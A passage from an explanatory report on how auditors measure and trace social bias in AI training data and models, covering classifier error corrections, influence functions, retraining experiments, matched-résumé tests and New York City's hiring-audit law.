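In the example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true share. Lee and colleagues also show that errors make low rates look higher and high rates look lower. With the error rates in this example, the raw count is too high whenever the true share is below about 9%.

The auditor has to estimate the error rates from documents that people have labelled, and small mistakes in those rates have large effects on the result. If the auditor took the specificity to be 99.1% instead of 99%, the corrected estimate would be 0.21%, twice the truth. At 98.9%, it would be slightly below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same formula, sets negative estimates to zero. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applies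 a correction to 2,977 incident logs from British police. The correction lowered the estimate for every type of vulnerability, but the ranges for the rarer types remained wide.

People would have to label about 38,000 documents to measure the specificity in the example to within 0.1 percentage points. An auditor with that many labels would hardly need the classifier's count. If the documents were drawn at random, about 38 of them would be hostile, which is enough to estimate the true share to within about 0.03 points, compared with about 0.11 points for the corrected machine count.

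For rare content, it is better to use the classifier to choose what people read. If they labelled 8,000 flagged and 30,000 unflagged documents and weighted the results as in any stratified sample, the margin would fall to about 0.013 points. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that Pinterest uses to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. The system samples items with high risk scores more often, then weights them to undo the effect. It never uses the scores as labels. A language model labels the sampled items, and experts' labels are used to check its accuracy.

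Errors that differ between groups are worse for an audit of bias, because they can show a difference where none exists. Suppose that 1% of the texts about women and 1% of the texts about men are hostile, and that a classifier finds 90% of the hostile texts in each group. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the non-hostile texts about men and 3% of those about women, it will flag 1.9% of all texts about men and 3.9% of all texts about women. The auditor would report about twice as much hostility towards women as towards men. Correcting this requires a separate hand-labelled sample for each group.

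*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) used classifiers to label the politics of training documents and found left-leaning documents 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The classifiers had been checked against labelled data, but if political documents are a small part of a corpus, even a slight tendency to mislabel neutral documents as one side's could change the ratio considerably.

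In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further right than another's. The best models they tested led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models did so for half. The most common error was missing a real difference. Newer models may do better, but a model's labelling accuracy explained little of the risk. How close a result was to the threshold for statistical significance mattered much more.

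A dishonest auditor can also choose the model and prompt that give the result they want. By trying different models and a few rewordings of the prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Auditors should therefore choose a model and a prompt before they see any results, especially if they are developers auditing their own data.

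Statistical corrections reduced false findings but increased the share of real differences that were missed, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false findings to about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when human and machine labels were mixed without a correction. Larger differences deserve more confidence. A labeller's errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a 206% increase on their own, but they could more easily account for Girrbach and colleagues' smaller figures, such as 13% for South Asian people.

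### Labels without a right answer

All of these corrections assume that each item has a true label, which is doubtful for race in photographs. When two people labelled the 648 images in Girrbach and colleagues' check, their agreement on race had a kappa of 0.654. Kappa is (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *a* is the share of items on which two labellers agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. The average kappa between the classifier and a person was 0.638.

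The classifier thus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a good result for a classifier meant to imitate human perception, but it also means that its measured accuracy depends on whose labels count as correct, and better annotators might not resolve the disagreements. People disagreed most about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian, and the classifier also did worse on these groups. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that perceived race is substantially subjective.

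The dataset doesn't record how the people in the photographs identify. Appearance may be more relevant for studying what a model learned, since an image model learns only from the picture and its caption. But an auditor who wants to know whether a dataset represents a country's population would need to know how the people in it identify, because a census asks people to describe themselves.

High agreement between human annotators also does not guarantee that machine labels are safe. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well annotators agreed on a task and how often machine labels led to a wrong conclusion.

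### Assigning identities to strangers

Some objections to this work would apply even if the classifier were perfect. Nobody asked the people in LAION-400M whether a model could assign them a sex and a race. Some of the labels will misgender people, and a scheme with only men and women leaves out anyone who is neither. The racial categories are inconsistent, since "Black" and "white" refer to skin colour, "East Asian" to geography and "Hispanic" to ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues do not discuss consent in detail, but they acknowledge the other problems. They also warn that labelling on this scale can make the prejudices of the time look like objective facts, and that later researchers may treat the labels as a standard.

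They defend the labelling by arguing that models already contain stereotypes about appearance, and that nobody can trace these to the data without labelling appearance. They describe the labels as perceptions, draw conclusions only about groups, and release the gender and race labels only on request, under terms that prohibit surveillance, predictive policing and commercial profiling. But the restriction is incomplete, because they also published a model-written description of each person, and some of these state that the person is a woman or is wearing traditional Middle Eastern clothes.

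Counting the labels is easier to justify than distributing them. The findings about crime words are totals, and publishing a total does not reveal how the classifier labelled any one person. Other researchers need the individual labels to check the totals or rebalance the data, which is a good reason to grant access on request. For new image collections, Girrbach and colleagues recommend asking people how they identify, where possible. That would avoid most of these objections, but it is practical only for datasets far smaller than LAION-400M.

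## Tracing a biased output to its training data

An auditor who has found a biased output can try to trace it to the training data that caused it. Searching the training data for the words in the output takes the least computation. Estimating how much each training item influenced the output takes more. Changing the data and retraining the model takes the most, but it is the only direct test. All three methods can fail to identify a source, because a bias often comes from a very large number of items or from a late stage of training.

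### Matching the output's words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that finds passages of a model's answer in its training data. It works for three of the Allen Institute's open models. The training data of the largest comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool has five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, and keeps the longest version of each. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence.
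2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long or to contain unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search score that rises with the number of words, especially rare ones, that a document shares with the question and answer.

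The tool uses the same kind of sorted index as infini-gram, so the first three steps take only 4.46 seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens.

Liu and colleagues warn users against interpreting the documents as causes of the answer. Suppose a model writes a reference for a woman and calls her "a warm and caring colleague". The tool may show ten pages that contain this phrase, but the model could have written it without seeing any of them. An auditor also can't detect bias from these pages alone, because bias depends on how often the data describes men the same way. The auditor would have to use an ordinary search to count how often the phrase is used for each sex.

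Word-for-word matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the method on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, matching scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that matching works well for memorised facts but cannot explain how a model combined several sources.

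*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to match a model's moral judgements to its training data, and found that 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's written reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is much shorter than the reasoning, so it would have few matches anyway. But short decisions are still hard for an auditor to trace, since the biased part of an output may be a single word such as "reject", which matches millions of documents.

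### Estimating the influence of each item

A better question is how the output would change if a particular item were missing from the training data. Answering it exactly would take one new training run per item. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the answer from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(θ\*, *z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(θ\*, *z*)

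Here *z* is the training item, *z*′ is the output in question, and θ\* is the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. *L* is the loss, which for text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The gradient ∇*L* lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of the loss's second derivatives, averaged over the training data, which measure how steeply the loss curves. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the item's gradient into an estimate of how far the item moved each parameter. The raised ᵀ means multiplying this list of estimates by the output's gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Dividing the score by the number of training items, *n*, gives the estimated change in the output's loss if the item were removed. A positive score means that removing the item would make the output less likely.

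The calculation is easy for a model with one parameter. Suppose *p* is the probability that a nurse is "she", and the training data has 80 sentences with "she" and 20 with "he", so training sets *p* to 0.8. The gradient is −1/0.8 = −1.25 for a "she" sentence and 1/0.2 = 5 for a "he" sentence, and the Hessian is 6.25. The influence of one "she" sentence on the output "she" is therefore (−1.25 × −1.25) / 6.25 = 0.25, or 0.0025 after dividing by 100. In this case, it is also easy to retrain and check:

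| Sentences removed | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| One with "she" | +0.0025 | +0.0025 |
| One with "he" | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Sixty with "she" | +0.15 | +0.47 |

The estimates for single sentences are very accurate. In the last row, the sum of sixty of these estimates is less than a third of the true effect, because each one is calculated as if the other sentences stay in the training data.

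For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries, which makes it too large to compute or invert. Researchers approximate it or leave it out. GradSim, the simplest method, leaves it out and only checks whether the two gradients point the same way. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how their entries vary together. K-FAC approximates the Hessian with a set of smaller tables for each layer.

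Even with these shortcuts, the program must compute a gradient for every training item. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used TrackStar to do this for an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) of its training data. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the data, and Olmo 3's pretraining set is 37 times as large.

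The formula also assumes that training has minimized the loss, which developers of large models rarely do. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual remedies change what the formula estimates. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) adds that one training item's effect is spread so thinly over the parameters that it is hard to distinguish from noise, and proposes comparing a model's activations instead.

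### An early success with word embeddings

The clearest success in tracing a social bias dates from 2018. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. They trained embeddings on 20 years of *New York Times* articles and, separately, on Simple English Wikipedia. Their main measure of bias was how much more closely science words were associated with male words than arts words were. In the *Times* embeddings, the difference was 1.14 standard deviations.

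They used a version of the influence formula to estimate every document's contribution to this score. When they removed sets of documents and retrained the embeddings, the new scores matched their predictions almost perfectly (*r*² of at least 0.985). Of 40 sets chosen by the formula, 38 changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets, about as many as expected by chance.

Removing 0.07% of the newspaper's articles reversed the bias. In the Wikipedia corpus, removing ten documents reduced the bias by 40%, whereas removing ten chosen by a simpler method based on word co-occurrence reduced it by 4%. A reader could see why most of the influential articles affected the bias. For example, a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all men, increased it, and an article on the obstacles facing women in astronomy decreased it. Some of the most influential articles contained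 only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, so a search for those words would have missed them.

Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that these results look slightly better than they are. Many of the influential documents contained "hers" or were about astronomy, and "hers" and "astronomy" were the rarest words in their parts of the test. A few documents can greatly change a rare word's vector, and therefore the bias score. Removing a typical document had so little effect that variation between training runs hid it, so the researchers removed sets of documents.

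### Influence in language models

For language models, researchers have mostly tested influence functions on grammar and facts, where it is easier to say which data should matter. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one set of models on a full corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens and another on the same corpus without the sentences containing a particular feature, such as reflexive pronouns. They kept the test cases that the first set got right and the second got wrong, so the missing sentences must have made the difference. Then they checked whether influence scores identified those sentences.

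To isolate the feature, they compared each item's influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical wrong one:

Δ*I*(*z*) = *I*(*z*, correct) − *I*(*z*, wrong)

An auditor could do the same with "the nurse said she" and "the nurse said he".

With the best method, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the right feature for one type of grammar, but only 30% did for reflexives. With BM25, a standard search score, 100% did for reflexives. For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", no method exceeded 35%. Many of the high-scoring sentences without the right feature were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

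A high score is therefore a reasonable clue but weak proof. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of 270 small models trained with different groups of data removed, also cautions that the scores may not predict how large an effect removing data will have. They can miss a group of redundant sentences because each one matters only when all the others are gone.

Tracing bias to fine-tuning data is more promising, because the data is smaller and can have a concentrated source of bias. To test a method that allows for randomness in training, *f-INE* (2025) added 50 slanted examples about each of several subjects to a small fine-tuning set. One example contained a list of two of Joe Biden's diplomatic initiatives, followed by a remark that critics thought they were more about optics than change. Training on such examples makes a model's answers more negative about the person. *Understanding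 Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looked for bias in people's ratings of a model's answers, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Influence scores detected the biased ratings, but worked better when influence was measured on examples chosen for the bias in question, so this method, too, depends on the auditor having a particular bias in mind.

### Retraining on altered data

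An auditor who suspects that certain documents cause a bias can test this by changing them and training the model again. Retraining from scratch is rarely affordable, but Nadkarni and colleagues weakened gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 by swapping pronouns in its training data and repeating only a few hundred steps from a saved copy of the half-trained model. This method requires saved copies and the training data in its original order, which very few developers publish. Training small models on small corpora also saves money, and *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found that a model trained on one such corpus could show biases similar to those of a larger, older model.

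Comparing one run of each version is not enough. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated exactly the same steps on the same data, so they ran each version several times. They attribute this variation to the way training is split across processors.

Retraining also provided a check on two ways of finding relevant documents. Replacing the documents that BM25, which scores word overlap, ranked highest for a set of science questions and then retraining the smaller model lowered its accuracy on those questions from 89.8% to 48.3%. When a neural search model chose the documents to replace, accuracy fell to 59.4%, so BM25 found more of the documents that mattered. Neither method found them all, because accuracy stayed above the 25% that the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

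### Composition and size

Retraining can also show what kind of change is worth making. Collecting more data might help if the bias came mainly from having too little, because the errors could average out, but more data in the same mixture would not help if the mixture caused the bias.

The evidence suggests that stereotypes in a model depend more on the mixture of its training data than on the amount. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared image models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion examples and found that the larger dataset did not reduce the association between gender and occupation. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 versions of CLIP and found that the choice of dataset predicted bias better than any other design decision,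 while the model's architecture hardly mattered. Models trained on datasets with sophisticated quality filters tended to be more biased.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tried to separate the effect of the training data's size from that of its source, also with released versions of CLIP. They measured how unevenly the models linked groups to crime and to unflattering traits. They write that enlarging LAION from 400 million to 2 billion images increased bias, but in their detailed results bias rose in 14 of 24 comparisons and fell in 10. On average, the fivefold enlargement raised or lowered a score by 0.40, and switching between LAION and OpenAI's private data at the same size raised or lowered it by 0.64. The source mattered more than the size, though not overwhelmingly, and neither dataset was consistently fairer.

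Ghate and colleagues and Al Sahili and colleagues compared existing models, which can differ in ways other than those being compared. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024), Ali, Panda and colleagues instead trained four sizes of BERT, an older language model, each separately on Wikipedia, on web text from Common Crawl, and on both. The larger models showed more of the bias in their training data. As model size increased, those trained on web text completed sentences about groups such as Muslims or gay people more negatively, while those trained on Wikipedia showed stronger gender stereotypes. The web text was itself more negative about these groups, and Wikipedia's articles related to occupations had more male pronouns.

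Training on more data can introduce some biases and reduce others. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* found that only the CLIP models trained on the largest dataset had learned to judge trustworthiness from faces as people do. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), however, reports that models trained on more data did better on a test with misleading backgrounds. Extra data may help a model stop relying on an accidental confound, but it is less likely to remove a stereotype found across the whole web.

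This may also be why ordinary changes to the mixture do so little. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared 25 language models that differed only in their pretraining data. They used pairs of sentences such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and measured how often a model found the stereotyped version more probable. An unbiased model would score 50%. Five blends of two web corpora scored between 61.0% and 63.5% on one test, with no steady trend as the proportions changed:

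| Share of the corpus DCLM-Baseline | Bias score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

Training a smaller model ten times with different random starting points gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.84 points on the same test. Five runs with that much variation would typically span about 2 points by chance, and these five span 2.5. The blends were all English text, mostly from the web, so they probably contained much the same stereotypes. Swapping pronouns or balancing occupations in the training data changes the relevant pattern directly and has clearer effects.

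Nobody yet knows how to use such results to choose training data that will produce a desired output. *Position* (2026) asks what share of women the training pictures for each profession should contain for an image generator to match official labour statistics, and lists this as an open problem. Counts from LAION-400M can predict which occupations a model will associate with women, but not how those associations would change if the model were trained on a different mixture of data.

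### Why there is often no culprit

In the nurse example, removing one "she" sentence lowers the probability of "she" from 80% to 79.8%. All 80 sentences have the same influence, and each is unobjectionable, so an auditor who asked for the most influential one would get an arbitrary answer. Removing 60 of them, however, would eliminate the bias. Real stereotypes probably work much the same way. Yahia and colleagues found that a model tended to prefer the stereotyped wording where the corpus paired the words more often. They also found that most of the bias appeared in roughly the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning to predict ordinary text.

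Information can also reach a model by many routes. Sindlinger and colleagues removed from the training data every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, and many that mentioned only one. The Wikipedia model had originally learned about 660 of the tested facts, and removing the sentences prevented it from learning only 261 of them. A model can learn a stereotype by far more routes than it can learn a fact such as the capital of Poland. Some biases come from data with no visible connection to them.

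The cause may also lie in a later stage of training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven base models, which had only had pretraining, and the chat model made from each. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They reversed the roles and the question to cancel out any preference for a position or a word. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China, but the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

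In six of the seven pairs, the later training moved the model in the direction one might expect given its maker's country. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. Seven pairs is a small sample, though, and only Qwen clearly favoured China after the later training. Bladon and Bent also accept that the base models may have had preferences their questions did not reveal. Their title attributes the bias to people, but comparing models before and after the later training cannot show which examples or ratings caused the change, or who chose them.

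Later training can also reduce the bias visible in a model's output. The base version of another Chinese model, GLM 4, strongly favoured some countries over others, while the chat version hardly did. Bladon and Bent suspect that this base model had already had some later training, which makes the example uncertain. Still, an auditor who tested only the chat model would have had no reason to look for bias in the pretraining data.

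Other biases change much less. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes mostly survived the later stages of training, and *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that most base models already had political stances that matched their data. An auditor should therefore test the base model first, if the developer has released it. If the base model shows the same bias as the chat model, pretraining is the more likely source, and there may be no small set of documents responsible for it. If the bias appears only in the chat model, the auditor can concentrate on the fine-tuning data, which is far smaller, but developers who publish a model's weights often keep this data private too.

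## Testing the model with matched inputs

An auditor can test a model for a particular bias without seeing its training data. The auditor gives the model two inputs that differ in one attribute, such as the name on a job application, and compares the answers. This requires only black-box access, and because the inputs are otherwise identical, a consistent gap between the answers must come from that difference. But the gap is often only a few percentage points, which a small test can easily miss, and its direction can change with the question, the prompt and the way the auditor signals the attribute.

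### From employers to models

Social scientists developed this method to study employers. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers invented applications with the same qualifications and vary a sign of the applicant's identity. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known one in 2004. Résumés with white-sounding names such as Emily received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha, according to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025).

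*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research that followed. More than 140 studies in 30 countries found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination that changed little over time. In one of the largest, with over 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Another review found that employers discriminated at least as severely against older, disabled and less attractive candidates.

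The design works even better on a model than on an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so researchers usually have to compare averages across many employers. If a model keeps no memory between requests, researchers can give it both copies and compare its two decisions.

### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose an auditor sends 2,500 résumés to a model twice, once with a white-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding name, and asks each time whether to interview the applicant. The results might look like this:

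| | Black-sounding name: interview | Black-sounding name: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name: interview | 1,000 | 225 | 1,225 |
| White-sounding name: reject | 132 | 1,143 | 1,275 |
| Total | 1,132 | 1,368 | 2,500 |

The model would interview 49.0% of applicants under the white-sounding names and 45.3% under the Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. It made the same decision both times in 2,143 pairs, so these pairs provide no evidence of which name it favours. In the other 357, called discordant pairs, the decision changed with the name.

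McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant pairs. If the model favoured neither kind of name, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* pairs going one way and *c* going the other, the test statistic is

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

In the example, *z* is 93 / √357, or about 4.9. Chance alone produces a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, and one beyond 4.9 about one time in a million.

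A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so some discordant pairs would occur without any bias. These random changes tend to cancel out in *b* − *c* but add to *b* + *c*, so the test allows for them. A large number of discordant pairs is therefore evidence of bias only if they disproportionately favor one version of the prompt.

The same tilt in a test of 300 résumés would produce about 27 discordant pairs against 16:

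| | 2,500 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Interview only with the white-sounding name | 225 | 27 |
| Interview only with the Black-sounding name | 132 | 16 |
| Gap | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |
| *z* | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 2.2 to 5.2 points | −0.6 to 7.9 points |

The smaller test would not reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96, so an auditor might wrongly report that the model was fair. A test with 300 pairs would miss a bias of this size about 60% of the time. The auditor would need about 800 pairs to detect it 80% of the time.

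Adding more names to the same few résumés is a poor way to reach that number. A model's answers about one résumé tend to be similar, so ten pairs from one résumé provide less information than ten pairs from ten résumés. Keita and colleagues made several pairs from each résumé and averaged the differences for each résumé before testing them.

Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. If the auditor had used 2,500 different applicants for each kind of name and found the same interview rates, *z* would have been only about 2.6, because ordinary differences between applicants would have added noise. When the model's answer is a number, such as a salary, the auditor instead divides the average difference within pairs by its standard error.

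### Selection rates and New York's law

Audits of real hiring tools usually compare selection rates between groups of actual applicants. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. In the worked example, the ratio is 45.3 / 49.0, or 0.92, so the model would pass despite very strong evidence that it responds to names.

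Anzenberg and colleagues calculated impact ratios for several language models on about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate and a job. They counted a candidate as selected if the model's score was at or above its median. These are some of the results:

| Group | GPT-4o: selected | GPT-4o: ratio | Llama 4 Maverick: selected | Llama 4 Maverick: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 76.6% | 1.000 | 66.2% | 1.000 |
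| Hispanic or Latino | 71.7% | 0.936 | 46.7% | 0.705 |
| White | 68.5% | 0.895 | 56.9% | 0.859 |
| Black or African American | 65.9% | 0.860 | 53.7% | 0.810 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 59.3% | 0.774 | 46.2% | 0.698 |

GPT-4o selected women and men almost equally often, with a ratio of 0.997, but its ratio for race was below 0.8. Every language model in the comparison had a ratio below 0.8 for at least one combination of race and sex. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and Eightfold's product had the best ratio for race, 0.957. Someone without a stake in the result should therefore repeat the comparison.

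These ratios cannot show that a model responded to race, because the researchers had removed names and other personal details from the résumés, and the groups may have differed in experience or in the jobs they applied for. A tool that ignores names but favours graduates of certain universities would pass a matched-input test on names, yet it could have a very low impact ratio. An employer would therefore want to know both results.

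New York City based a law, Local Law 144 of 2021, on the impact ratio. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless someone has audited it for bias and applicants have received notice. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year, and the employer must post a summary online. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not itself stop an employer from using a tool with a poor result.

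The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer who treats the tool's score as one factor among several may be exempt. This exemption seems a mistake, because people in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment largely followed a biased system's advice even though they made the final choice.

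Enforcement was weak in the law's first two years. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period. Rejected applicants also can't easily tell when they have reason to complain, because nobody can detect a bias of a few points from a single rejection.

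The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It now has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale predicted more aggressive enforcement in a client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create an office for complaints about AI.

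### Twelve versions of 2,484 résumés

The most detailed matched-input study of hiring so far appeared in November 2026. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymous résumés in 24 occupational categories from a public dataset and completed each one in twelve versions, for women and men from six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in four kinds of cue:

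- a name with a title, such as Mrs. or Mr.
- pronouns
- a clause about memberships and, for some groups, a language
- descriptions that people associate with women or men, such as "empathetic" or "decisive"

Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) processed all 29,808 versions in two roles. One was a recruiter working under time pressure with no training in avoiding bias, and the other was a senior expert with fairness training and standard procedures. For each version, each model in each role had to estimate a salary three times with different instructions, recommend ten jobs and write a short recommendation, for a total of 1,490,400 planned requests.

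Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions in both roles. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the average for the female versions, and it favoured the male versions in all six groups. It also remained across 48 ways of analysing the data, with different rules for outliers and unclear answers.

| Model | Recruiter, whole profile | Recruiter, told to use only the name | Senior expert, whole profile |
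|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $1,130 (1.4%) | $2,297 (2.9%) | $829 (1.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | $899 (1.2%) | $1,774 (2.2%) | $756 (1.0%) |
| DeepSeek | $1,924 (2.3%) | $3,486 (4.5%) | $1,763 (2.0%) |
| Llama | $2,082 (2.2%) | $1,009 (1.3%) | $2,715 (2.8%) |
| Mistral | $2,088 (2.1%) | $4,846 (4.3%) | $2,301 (2.6%) |

In the middle column, the models received the whole résumé with an instruction to base the salary on the name. This widened the gap for every model except Llama. The instruction may have made them rely more on the name, so the whole-profile figures are a better guide to ordinary use. Across all three instructions, the senior role narrowed the gap significantly in seven of fifteen comparisons and widened it in two, so it did not reliably help.

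Someone looking at individual résumés could easily miss this. The average gaps were only 0.12 to 0.37 of their standard deviation across résumés, so for many résumés the female version got the same salary or a higher one. In a test of 100 résumés, a model at the bottom of that range would probably appear unbiased.

### How much came from the name

The male and female versions differed in wording as well as names, so the main comparison could not show whether models were responding to the person's sex. In one example, the woman is a "people manager" and the man a "technical lead", jobs that an employer might pay differently whatever the person's name.

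To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues drew 300 of the résumés and combined each set of names, titles and pronouns with each set of descriptions. They gave the white and Black versions to four models, leaving out GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had retired it. The table shows how much male names and male-associated wording each raised the estimated salary. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

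| Model | Recruiter: name | Recruiter: wording | Senior expert: name | Senior expert: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | −0.19%* | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45%* | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47%* | +2.85% |

The wording had a detectable effect in all eight cases, and the name in four. In those four, the name accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. These results are the clearest evidence of bias in the study, because nothing about the applicant's work or character had changed. The wording effect is harder to judge, because a different word on a résumé may be a legitimate reason for a different salary, but it could still disadvantage women if they describe themselves in the less rewarded way.

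### Three outputs, three impressions

An auditor who sends each prompt only once can mistake a model's ordinary variation for gender bias. For recruiters, the top five job titles recommended for women and for men overlapped by 0.127 to 0.372, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. But when the researchers sent GPT-4o-mini the same prompt twice, for eight other résumés, the two lists overlapped by only 0.517. The women's and men's lists for those résumés overlapped by 0.527, so the difference between them came from the model's ordinary variation. A small difference remained in the main study, where the first job listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men.

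The written recommendations were warmer about women and more often described men as assertive. Most of this came from the models repeating words that the researchers had put into the résumés. After the researchers removed those words from both recommendations in each pair, the difference in warmth nearly disappeared for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral in the recruiter role, but 70% of it remained for DeepSeek.

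An audit of salaries would therefore have found a consistent advantage for men, an audit of job lists would have found little, and an audit of recommendations could have concluded that the models favored women. Because the result depends on the output tested, an employer should test the output it plans to use.

Race had less consistent effects than sex. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. The groups' cues also differed in strength. When the researchers asked four models to identify the applicant's group, the models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the white versions only 8% of the time. For most of the rest, they answered that they couldn't tell. A gap between Black and white applicants could therefore arise partly because the models could identify the Black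 applicants' group but usually not the white applicants'.

The résumés came from a résumé-building site, and all five models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current hiring tools.

### Cues that survive anonymisation

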